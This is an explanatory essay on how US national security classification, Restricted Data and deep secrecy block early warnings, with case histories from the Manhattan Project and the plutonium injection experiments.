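# National security classification as a blind spot for early warning in democracies

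## What is classification, and how do warnings reach the public?

National security classification is the system a government uses to restrict who may see information that it judges would damage the country's security if disclosed. Most countries have some version of it. In the United States it covers military plans, intelligence sources, diplomatic exchanges, weapons designs and a good deal of science and technology. Officials who disclose such material without permission can lose their jobs, and some have gone to prison under the Espionage Act, the 1917 law that prosecutors use against unauthorized disclosure of national defence information.

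Democracies also depend on disclosure to find out what is going wrong. Warnings often come from an employee who complains, an outside scientist who publishes a measurement or a reporter who obtains a memo. Each is an early-warning channel, meaning any route by which someone who notices a danger can alert people able to act. Classification closes some of these channels, often for reasons unrelated to the danger.

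Governments can have good reasons for secrecy. In July 2026 President Trump said that an official, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official quoted in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said careless release could lead to the loss of working cyber exploits, relationships with foreign governments, and lives. The question is how much warning is lost to secrecy, and how much of that loss a government could avoid while still protecting what needs protection. It also applies now to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because since June 2026 the US government has used a classified threshold to select models for review before release.

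### Who classifies, and by what test

Congress has legislated on parts of the system, but presidents have set most of the policy by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The governing text is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under it an official may classify an item only if four conditions hold:

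- The official has written authority to classify.
- The government owns or controls the information, or had someone produce it. (For private AI research, a lot turns on what counts as control.)
- The subject falls into one of eight categories, which include intelligence methods, foreign relations and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security".
- The official can reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

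The classification level depends on the severity of the expected damage. An item is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The order does not define the difference between serious and exceptionally grave, so officials must use their judgement. When in significant doubt, they must choose the lower level or leave the item unclassified, but outsiders cannot enforce this rule in court. Officials may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment.

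Few people can make this decision from scratch, which is called original classification. The Information Security Oversight Office, a small office in the National Archives, oversees the system. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts 1,661 people with this authority, 694 of whom can classify information as Top Secret. Everyone else classifies derivatively. An analyst who paraphrases a Secret report copies its marking onto the new document. An engineer whose subject appears in a classification guide, the agency's list of which facts are secret and at what level, takes the marking from the guide. The Federation of American Scientists' *New executive order* reports that agencies had more than two thousand such guides in use when President Obama signed the order.

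Nearly all classification happens this second way. In fiscal 2016, there were 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one, according to official figures relayed by Price (2017) in *National Archives*. Someone who writes up a new hazard at a secret facility therefore rarely gets to weigh whether the public ought to know. The writer checks whether the memo contains anything on the list and, if it does, marks it. The lists vary in quality. Of nine guides that the Information Security Oversight Office examined in fiscal 2024, three failed to give specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the reader.

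### Who may see it

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, which is granted after official vetting, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. The Obama administration's order defines need to know as a determination within the executive branch that the person requires the specific information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. A Top Secret clearance therefore gives no general right to read Top Secret papers, and being worried about something does not create a need to know.

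Some classified material has further restrictions. Intelligence agencies divide what they learn from sensitive sources into compartments and admit people to each one separately. A few top officials, such as the Secretary of Defense, can also create a special access programme, with tighter rules than the classification level requires, if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that normal vetting will not protect it. The number of people with access must stay "reasonably small". Even watchdogs face limits. For the most sensitive programmes, an agency head may admit only the director of the Information Security Oversight Office from that office. The very existence of some programmes, called unacknowledged or "black", is secret.

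### How the secrecy is meant to end

Every original classification decision is supposed to include a date for declassification. The default is ten years if the official cannot name an earlier date, and the official may extend it to 25. At 25 years, records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, unless an agency head invokes one of nine exemptions. Most exempted records are declassified by 50 years, but the identities of human sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer.

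Some documents can be declassified sooner. Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular document, provided the request describes it well enough for staff to find it. In exceptional cases, an agency head may also decide that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage, but this decision is discretionary and no court can review it. Leaked information formally stays classified.

Declassification runs behind schedule. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), from a panel that advises the president and Congress, singles out two sets of papers from the 9/11 Commission. One is a 7,000-word summary of what the president's daily intelligence briefings contained about al-Qaeda in the three years before the attacks, which is in effect a record of the warnings that reached the president. The other is seventeen transcripts of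 interviews, including with the president and vice president. Both were still classified more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's stated wishes.

### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information follows different rules. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the Atomic Energy Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The category excludes only data that the government has since declassified or removed from it. The Department of Defense's *Classification* (2020) explains that the Restricted Data marking is added to the usual classification levels, so a document may be marked "Secret//Restricted Data".

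Ordinary classification and Restricted Data differ mainly in how information comes under them. Ordinary classification requires an affirmative act by a government official, according to the National Academies' *A Description of the Current System*. Restricted Data requires no such act, because the statutory phrase is "all data", with no condition about who produced or owns it. On a plain reading, a physicist with no government ties who worked out a nuclear bomb design at home would hold Restricted Data before any official knew of it, which is why people call the category "born secret". *Communication of Restricted Data*, a section of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who has such data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and allows up to life imprisonment for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

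The ordinary classification system covers information in the government's hands and rests on an executive order, which a president can rewrite. The rules for Restricted Data are set by a statute that only Congress can change, and they also bind private people who never signed anything. Congress has worried about that reach before. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) devoted a chapter to Restricted Data, with findings and recommendations.

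### The four steps of a warning

For a warning to be useful, someone has to notice the danger and tell someone else. The information then has to be published or reach an overseer, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, and someone with power has to act on it. Different secrecy rules can interfere at each step.

In an invented case, a government plant on the edge of a small town makes a coating for a secret aircraft, and a solvent from the process has been seeping into the groundwater for years. Knowing the solvent would help a foreign engineer copy the coating, so the plant's classification guide lists the solvent's identity as Secret. The classification is proper, and nobody is covering anything up.

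The need-to-know rule, which limits access to classified information to people whose work requires it, makes hazards harder to notice. Suppose a solvent used at a classified plant is leaking into nearby wells. The technician who samples the wells does not know what the plant uses, and tests for a standard list of pollutants that does not include the solvent. The process chemists know about the solvent but never see the well data. The town doctor sees an unusual number of patients with liver disease but has no access to the well data and does not know about the solvent.

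Suppose one of the chemists lives in the town and makes the connection. Her nondisclosure agreement limits whom she can tell. She can go to her supervisor, but her memo becomes Secret if it names the solvent. She cannot tell the doctor or the county health officer, who have no clearance. If the plant is a special access programme, she cannot tell a cleared toxicologist at another agency either. The order lets her challenge a classification, with protection against retaliation and a right of appeal to an interagency panel, but that procedure is for people who think the marking is wrong, and she doesn't dispute it.

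Making the memo public is harder still. If she gives it to a reporter, she risks prosecution under the Espionage Act. If the reporter hears a rumour and files a Freedom of Information Act request, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that any records exist if their existence is itself classified. An oversight body could lawfully receive the memo if its staff have access to the programme, but someone would have to think to send it.

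If the plant had made bomb parts and the contaminant's identity had counted as Restricted Data, the doctor would have been holding Restricted Data even if he had identified the contaminant himself from blood samples. An older version of the Energy Department's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (*10 C.F.R. Subpart B*) barred officials from classifying nuclear information in order to delay the release of environmental or health and safety information. That rule might not have helped here, since nobody was trying to delay the release.

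Someone then has to act on the warning, but a senator who learns of the solvent in a closed briefing cannot tell the mayor, so the mayor cannot explain to residents why the wells should close, or order the right filter. The Obama administration's order allows an agency head, in an emergency, to disclose classified information to people without clearance "when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life". In the example, though, that decision belongs to the head of the agency that owns the plant, who may not consider a slow poisoning imminent.

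### Deep and shallow secrets

The townspeople's chances depend heavily on whether they know the plant has secrets. If they know it does classified work with chemicals, they can hire a hydrologist, press their senator or sue, but none of this will occur to them if they think it is a warehouse.

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow from deep secrets in 1988 for private dealings such as contracts, and the legal scholar David Pozen adapted the distinction to governments in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). A state secret is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that officials are withholding something relevant and have some idea what it is. It is deep if a small group of similarly placed officials conceals its existence from the public and from other officials, so that outsiders cannot learn about, check or influence it. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree, measured by how many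 people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

The sorts of people who know a secret matter more than one might expect. In Pozen's example, a CIA assassination plot known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials becomes a different kind of secret once several Justice Department lawyers hear of it, because their job is to ask whether it is legal. The equivalent in the contaminated town would be admitting one toxicologist to the programme. Timing matters too, because no one can influence the outcome if the disclosure comes after the policy is settled or the water has been drunk.

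Deep secrets hinder early warning because outsiders do not know they exist. Freedom-of-information law works by request, and Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010), a blog post written from the requesters' side, points out that nobody can easily request a record without knowing that there is something to request. Similarly, an outside expert who could have told officials that their plan was dangerous has no reason to come forward. Published rules help a little, because anyone who reads the executive order knows that certain kinds of secrets exist, but they help least with programmes nobody would have guessed at.

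Pozen also argues that deep secrecy may lead to leaks. An official who objects to a shallow secret can argue the case with many colleagues, and to some extent in public, without revealing it, but an official who objects to a deep secret may have nowhere to go except the press. Pozen's example is Thomas Tamm, the Justice Department lawyer who called the *New York Times* about a surveillance programme of the George W. Bush administration.

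This argument is based on reasoning about incentives and is hard to test. Pozen concedes that researchers can study only the deep secrets that have already come out, and can't know how those compare with the rest. Making a secret shallow, so that people know the government is withholding something, doesn't solve the problem either. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon points to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct, where the government keeps withholding the information even though the public knows it is doing so.

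There is also a case for deep secrecy, and one of Pozen's examples concerns a warning. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learns of an unfamiliar virus in one part of the country but does not yet know how severe it is or how it spreads. A public statement, even a vague one, would let people take precautions, but it might also start a panic and stigmatize those already ill. Officials therefore say nothing for a while, and if the virus turns out to be harmless to everyone else, they will seem to have chosen well. Pozen objects that this defence assumes the people keeping the secret are the right ones to decide what counts as a good outcome. Some residents might have preferred to see the early evidence and take their own precautions, but under deep secrecy they never learn that there was a choice to make.

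## What did Manhattan Project secrecy hide, and from whom?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, involved roughly half a million people. It was still a deep secret, in that outsiders did not know there was anything to ask about until President Truman announced the destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Several insiders tried to raise an alarm before or soon after that date, and historians can follow their attempts almost day by day. The secrecy began before the project did, and the Army did not start it.

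### The physicists' own censorship

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had feared since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history drawn from the physicists' letters and cables.

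Under Szilard's plan, physicists outside the dictatorships would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Most of the people he approached agreed, some reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused because they doubted that such a pact would hold and believed, wrongly, that the American press had already reported the main result. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. Its publication served as an early warning in both Britain and Germany. The physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office there.

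Szilard tried again in 1940. In February he asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper, which concluded that a reactor would probably work. That spring Fermi and a student measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows its neutrons without absorbing them, and the result suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would do. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but he complied after their senior colleague George Pegram came to agree with Szilard. By the summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, had persuaded journal editors to send him fission papers for vetting, and American publication on the subject stopped. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Fermi's later remark that secrecy "was not started by generals" but by physicists.

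Breit's committee had no government members. Physicists who understood a paper decided whether it was dangerous, and they passed the sensitive ones to a small circle of colleagues, who could still criticize the work. But outsiders could tell that research was being withheld. Time magazine reported that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one for lack of non-secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov saw that American papers on fission had vanished, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

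### Who was kept out

The Army took over the project in 1942, and General Leslie Groves divided the work into compartments. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what their own task required and could discuss it only with designated supervisors. Groves's general rule was "Stick to your knitting!", but scientists objected, and at Los Alamos, the design laboratory in New Mexico, director Robert Oppenheimer insisted on weekly talks where senior staff could discuss the whole problem.

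The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimated that about 485,000 people, or one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945. The usual figure of about 125,000 counts only those employed at the peak in June 1944, but people quit constantly. Construction crews at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, turned over at 20 percent a month. The vast majority of workers did not know what they were making. Bill Wilcox, who worked at the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*.

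Half a million people could take part in the Manhattan Project while its purpose stayed secret, because those who knew the purpose were mostly project scientists and officials with a stake in finishing the bomb.

Most members of Congress voted to fund the project without knowing its purpose. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a handful of leaders from each house about it in 1944 because he needed their help to secure the money. Harry Truman, then a senator, was not among them. He had chaired the committee that investigated waste in war spending, and in 1943 its inquiries led to the Hanford plant. Stimson asked him to leave the plant alone and Truman agreed, so the Senate's main watchdog on war contracts did not examine one of the largest. Truman learned little more as vice-president. Stimson mentioned a new explosive to him on 12 April 1945, the day Roosevelt died, and with Groves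 gave him a full briefing on 25 April, less than fifteen weeks before Hiroshima.

### Two warnings about using the bomb

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a small group advising Truman on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago branch, told his staff the next day. Seven of them, chaired by the physicist James Franck, replied in little more than a week with *The Franck Report* (1945), in which they urged the government to demonstrate the weapon before using it on a city. They warned of an arms race, argued that peacetime secrecy could not preserve an American monopoly, and thought other countries might have bombs within ten years, though the Soviet Union took only four.

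The Franck Report tested the internal channel under nearly ideal conditions. Franck and his colleagues had clearances and knew whom to address, and Franck took the report to Washington himself on 12 June. The Interim Committee's four scientific advisers, including Compton and Fermi, replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and on 21 June the committee reaffirmed its decision. It might have done the same after a public debate. But Franck's group could not appeal further by writing to a newspaper or finding a sympathetic senator, and people who knew more about Japan or diplomacy could not contribute because they did not know the question was being debated.

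Szilard had already taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, without success, so he tried to reach the president directly. In July he drafted a petition asking Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Seventy project scientists signed. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, first to Compton and then to Groves, who directed the project. It reached Stimson's office around 1 August, while Truman was abroad at the Potsdam conference, and there is no evidence that the president saw it. Szilard asked to publish the petition later that month, but an Army security officer told him it was classified Secret, even though the bomb had been front-page news for weeks.

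### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The third warning concerned a danger to everyone alive. In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked what the heat of an atomic explosion would do to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei repel one another but can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet.

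Oppenheimer took the question to Compton. Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview published by Horgan (2023) in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. The fullest surviving account of the argument is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first bomb test, Trinity.

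The three physicists compared how fast fusing nitrogen would add energy to a patch of hot air with how fast the patch would lose energy, mainly through escaping radiation that electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. A reaction can sustain itself only if the gains exceed the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that, at high enough energies, every pair that touched would react. For other uncertain values, they generally chose the more dangerous option.

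Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at roughly a hundred billion degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Wellerstein, in a note to Horgan's article, says the physicists found that figure uncomfortably low. But no bomb could come near that temperature over a large enough volume. By the report's figures, the smallest ball of air that could hold in its own reaction products was 57 metres in radius, and heating it would take all the energy in about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. A ball that large would also lose energy in a second way, which would quench the reaction. The report still allowed for a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it called for further work.

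For the next quarter of a century, only insiders checked the calculations. Before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had Breit's group redo them from first principles, and the group reached essentially the same answer. In 1975, after a radiation physicist raised the fear again in print, the Livermore weapons laboratory ran the problem on its computers. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated 375-megaton explosion with fusion rates set far above the measured ones. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy.

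The government declassified both LA-602 and Breit's report on 2 February 1973, according to Batzel's references. Outside physicists therefore had to wait more than 27 years after Trinity to check a calculation on which, in principle, everyone's life had depended. Until then the public had mainly Bethe's word, though he did explain his reasons. In the March 1946 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) put the air or water around a bomb at about a million degrees, cooler than the centre of the sun, where comparable reactions take millions of years. He wrote that at the sun's temperature, the most likely reactions in water would fall short of sustaining themselves by a factor of at least 10²⁶. That margin is much larger than 1.6 because it applies to a far lower temperature.

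The physics showing that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere was sound, and stories about reckless scientists overstate the danger, but the project handled the question less well. Bethe told Horgan that Compton, the official Oppenheimer had taken the concern to, never saw the calculations and was still uneasy years later. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton said he would have stopped the project if the odds of disaster had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated odds were slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. No evidence has surfaced that the scientists raised the question with an elected official before the test.

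Outsiders raised the question of ignition as soon as the bomb became public. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, wrote to Bethe before the 1946 naval tests to ask whether an underwater explosion might ignite the sea, and officials forwarded his letter to Groves. Bridgman was wrong about the risk, but he could not have asked about it while the bomb was secret.

LA-602 also mentioned that radioactive contamination from very large explosions might become catastrophic worldwide. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) estimated how many bombs that would take. The file copy of the 1947 paper has a stamp changing its classification to unclassified after two reviews in 2024.

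### The press before and after Hiroshima

Wartime press censorship in the United States was mostly voluntary. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium and a list of related subjects. Several thousand journalists could tell from the request which subjects mattered. At Hanford, where the Army had moved about 1,200 residents off their land, the commanding officer made his own deal with the local papers to keep the site out of the news, according to the Nuclear Museum. Editors had good reason to cooperate during a war, but the deal left people living around a new kind of chemical and nuclear plant without local reporters who would ask what it released.

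Groves did admit one journalist, William Laurence, the science reporter of the *New York Times*, who became the project's official chronicler in the spring of 1945. In *The hell bomb*, he describes touring Los Alamos with Oppenheimer among his guides and hearing about a far more powerful "superatomic bomb" before the first atomic bomb was finished. He knew more about American nuclear plans than almost anyone in Congress, but he had to agree to print nothing until the Army was ready.

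Reports of radiation sickness tested this arrangement within a month. The Australian reporter Wilfred Burchett reached Hiroshima alone in early September 1945, and on 5 September the London *Daily Express* published his report that people who had seemed unhurt by the blast were dying of what he called an atomic plague. American officers denied it. Groves took reporters to the Trinity site to show them how little radioactivity remained, and Laurence's article of 12 September treated the Japanese accounts as propaganda. General Thomas Farrell, Groves's deputy, said after inspecting Hiroshima that the ruins had no dangerous radioactivity.

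Farrell was largely right about the ruins. Both bombs had burst high in the air, and by September little radioactivity remained on the ground. But the patients Burchett saw had received their dose from the explosion itself, and the denials blurred the difference between that dose and radiation from the ruins. The project had its own radiation doctors, who could have explained the difference. Occupation censors meanwhile restricted what Japanese papers could print. Many Americans first grasped what the illness was like from John Hersey's "Hiroshima", which followed six survivors and filled the *New Yorker* of 31 August 1946. For radiation sickness, the disclosure lag was a month for readers of the *Daily Express* and about a year for much of the American public. Fallout from Trinity and the project's injections of plutonium into hospital patients took much longer to become public.

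### Did the secrecy work?

Popular histories often call the bomb the best-kept secret of the war. It depends on whom one asks about.

| Who | When they learned of the bomb programme |
| --- | --- |
| Soviet intelligence | 1941, from sources in Britain; by late 1944, from inside Los Alamos |
| A few leaders of Congress | 1944 |
| Truman | Full briefing on 25 April 1945 |
| Most project workers, the rest of Congress and the public | 6 August 1945 |

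Two physicists at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union much of the information it wanted. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British team, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, an American, had made contact with Soviet agents in autumn 1944, just after he turned nineteen. Neither knew the other was spying. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin had known about the project for longer than Truman had. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

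The project's security officers did not know that spies had succeeded. An official history written in 1944 concluded that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information". The government released that passage only in 2014, as Aftergood (2014) reported in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

The officers did catch loose talk. They handled more than 1,500 leak cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists note *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), which takes the count from the declassified project history. Most seem to have been accidental. In 1943 investigators looked into clergymen in the South who were preaching about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless Bible college pamphlet. Wellerstein's research on wartime leaks includes a more embarrassing case. In March 1944 a Cleveland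 columnist back from a holiday in New Mexico published a piece about a forbidden city run by a "second Einstein", and nobody followed it up.

The 1,500 known cases amount to about three per thousand people in a workforce of 485,000, which is impressive discipline. According to the history, this was due more to patriotism than to fear, although an employee caught talking usually got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. But such discipline works on people who mean to obey. It contained the warnings of Szilard and Franck, who kept to official channels, but did not stop Fuchs and Hall from passing information to the Soviet Union.

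The strongest defence of the secrecy is that Germany learned so little. German physicists held in England were astonished by the news of Hiroshima, and Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. In the classic example, Walther Bothe measured absorption in German graphite in January 1941 and concluded that pure carbon absorbed far too many neutrons. Germany relied on heavy water instead and never had enough. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's much lower figure in 1940 might have changed the course of the war.

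That claim now looks too strong. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked the wartime data and found that Bothe's graphite really was unsuitable because it contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons. The Americans succeeded after finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had no such supply and needed its coke for steel. By February 1942 its army knew about the boron and judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Bothe would have learned early on from Fermi's number that the fault lay in his sample, but he would still have had no better coke.

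Park and colleagues also give a contrasting example, in which Germany's own secrecy kept a correction from the physicist who needed it. The German army circulated its physicists' reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned directly that Wilhelm Hanle, a colleague in Göttingen, had found the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment.

Even in its strongest form, the graphite case supports withholding a few papers, chosen by physicists who could judge them, when a German bomb was a real fear. It gives much less support for keeping a Senate committee away from Hanford, and almost none for classifying Szilard's petition after Japan had surrendered.

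### The scientists' campaign

Truman's announcement turned the bomb from a deep secret into a shallow one. Six days later the government released the Smyth Report, a technical history of the project that left out the details of bomb design. Citizens could now argue about who should control the bomb, and the project's scientists joined in immediately.

The War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have left the military with a large role in atomic energy and set heavy penalties for security breaches. Scientists from Chicago, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge formed associations, lobbied Congress and supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put civilians in charge. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, the main author of the Franck Report and a founder of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked the Army to declassify the report for this campaign.

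The Army agreed, with cuts. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares the versions. Some changes protected technical facts, such as American interest in thorium as a nuclear fuel. Others were purely political. The censors removed a sentence saying that how the world first learned of the bomb might be of fateful importance. They blacked out another so thoroughly that Wellerstein could not read it until he found an original copy in 2014. It appears to warn that using the bomb early and unannounced might lead other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany". The *Bulletin* printed the censored text in May 1946, eleven months after Franck took the original to Washington.

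The scientists won on civilian control but not on secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, moved the whole enterprise from the Army to a commission of five civilians. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how Congress also carried the project's rigid wartime controls on information into the law, which was the origin of Restricted Data. LA-602 is dated thirteen days after Truman signed the act.

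## How did radiation experiments and fallout stay hidden?

The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the bomb programme from the Army on 1 January 1947. The files it inherited included reports on hospital patients whom project doctors had injected with plutonium. Within four months, officials had decided to keep such reports secret and had written down their reasons. This record is useful because historians usually have to guess whether an agency was hiding a military secret or an embarrassment.

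### The plutonium injections

By 1944 people at several project sites were handling plutonium, and some had inhaled or swallowed it. Their doctors had no good way to measure how much stayed in the body, because plutonium gives off alpha particles, which do not penetrate skin. They could measure how much came out in urine and faeces, but to calculate the amount in the body from that, they needed to know what share a person excretes each day. The surest way to find out was to give people a known dose. Moss and Eckhardt (1995), in *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory's own magazine, explain that the doctors wanted these estimates so that workers could be taken off the job once they neared the limit considered safe.

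On 16 August 1944, shortly after a young Los Alamos chemist accidentally swallowed some plutonium, Oppenheimer authorized research on detection methods. He asked that any biological work, which he thought might involve human subjects, be done elsewhere if possible. Nine days later the project's medical director, Stafford Warren, and the head of the Los Alamos health group agreed to use both animals and people. This account comes from the *ACHRE Report* of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a presidential inquiry that finished in 1995.

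The first patient was Ebb Cade, a construction worker in hospital at Oak Ridge after a car accident. On 10 April 1945 he received 4.7 micrograms of plutonium, according to the Nuclear Museum. By July 1947 doctors had injected eighteen people with plutonium, six with uranium and five with polonium. The largest plutonium doses, about 95 micrograms, went to two dying patients in Chicago. What the plutonium patients knew varied by hospital:

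| Hospital | Plutonium patients | Evidence about consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge | 1 | A doctor who said he gave the injection reported that nobody had asked Cade |
| Rochester | 11 | All the evidence suggests that none of them knew |
| Chicago | 3 | A doctor recalled telling patients that the substance was "not necessarily" for their benefit |
| San Francisco | 3 | Some may not have known; two doctors attested that one man, Elmer Allen, had agreed to an experimental procedure |

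None of these patients stood to benefit. The Advisory Committee judged the injections unethical, with the possible exception of the polonium cases, where the patients reportedly volunteered. It could not establish that plutonium had physically harmed anyone. The doctors had tried to limit the risk by choosing people they expected to die before a cancer could develop, but some of the diagnoses were wrong. San Francisco doctors injected Albert Stevens in 1945 believing he had stomach cancer, but he had an ulcer and lived until 1966.

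Wartime security explains only part of this secrecy. The existence of plutonium was secret until August 1945, so until then a doctor could not have told a patient what was being injected. But the government's Smyth Report named the element that month, and fifteen of the eighteen plutonium injections came later.

### The 1947 memo

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the Chicago patients. He saw nothing in it that the declassification guide didn't allow. On 28 February 1947 an AEC declassification officer disagreed. The officer thought the patients had probably consented but could find no statement saying so, and worried that the public would react badly to the report's "coldly scientific manner". The officer wrote that without the right paperwork, the doctors and the government could face "a devastating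 lawsuit". The AEC reclassified the report a month later.

In a memo on 17 April, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC made this a general rule. He wanted staff to withhold any document that referred to human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify it Secret (Deseret News, *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy*, 1994). The memo contained no military reason for this. The declassification staff applied the rule even to routine checks on plant workers and to accidental exposures, until another colonel narrowed it to experiments in which someone had deliberately put material into a human body.

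The AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, meanwhile set rules for future research. In a letter that April, he required some prospect that the treatment would help the patient, and two doctors to certify that the patient understood and was willing. In a second letter, in November, he called for "informed consent in writing". Officials then used the same conditions to decide which old experiments they could declassify. None of the seventeen plutonium injections carried out before the letters met the conditions, so their records stayed secret, even from the patients. Allen's, the eighteenth, took place in July, three months after the first letter.

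Some of the scientists objected. In July 1947 the declassification officer at Argonne, the successor to the project's Chicago laboratory, told the AEC that the laboratory's biology and health directors believed releasing the reports would not harm the national interest. The AEC refused. Robert Stone, a San Francisco doctor who had run the Chicago health division, asked to publish his research too. According to The Spokesman-Review, Wilson told him that all reports on human experiments would stay classified "except where the experimenter is the subject".

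A full account of the injections, finished in 1950, became the basis for plutonium safety rules across the industry. The public could not get it until 1971.

### From a footnote to an apology

The information came out in pieces. Scientific journals published some of the results, without names, in the early 1950s. In 1973 AEC-funded researchers began tracking down survivors and exhuming the dead, but falsely told Allen's doctor and several families that the work related to past medical treatment. The AEC held an internal inquiry in 1974. By then, newspapers had covered a different programme, in which a Cincinnati hospital gave cancer patients whole-body radiation while collecting data for the military. In 1981 *Mother Jones* published a long article on similar work at Oak Ridge.

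Congress knew the outline of the experiments by October 1986. After staff for Representative Edward Markey went through Energy Department files, the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986) described "frequent and systematic use of human subjects". It covered experiments on about 695 people, including the plutonium patients, and called for follow-up and compensation. In February 1987 the department replied that neither was justified, because there was no scientific reason to expect harm to anyone it was not already monitoring. Little more happened for almost seven years.

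Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, found a footnote about the injections in 1987 while reading about radioactive animal carcasses on an Air Force base. The documents identified patients only by codes. One mentioned a doctor in the small town of Italy, Texas, and a call to the town led her to the widow of Elmer Allen. Welsome identified five of the eighteen patients and published her series in November 1993.

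Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's Energy Secretary, had already begun reviewing her department's nuclear secrets that spring. After an aide told her that the series was coming, she added the experiments to the material she planned to disclose. She acknowledged them at a press conference on 7 December and soon said publicly that compensation seemed appropriate. Her department opened a telephone line for people who thought they had been subjects, and it received up to 700 calls an hour. In January 1994 Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee. *Building public trust*, the government's later response, recounts that he also told every federal agency to search its files.

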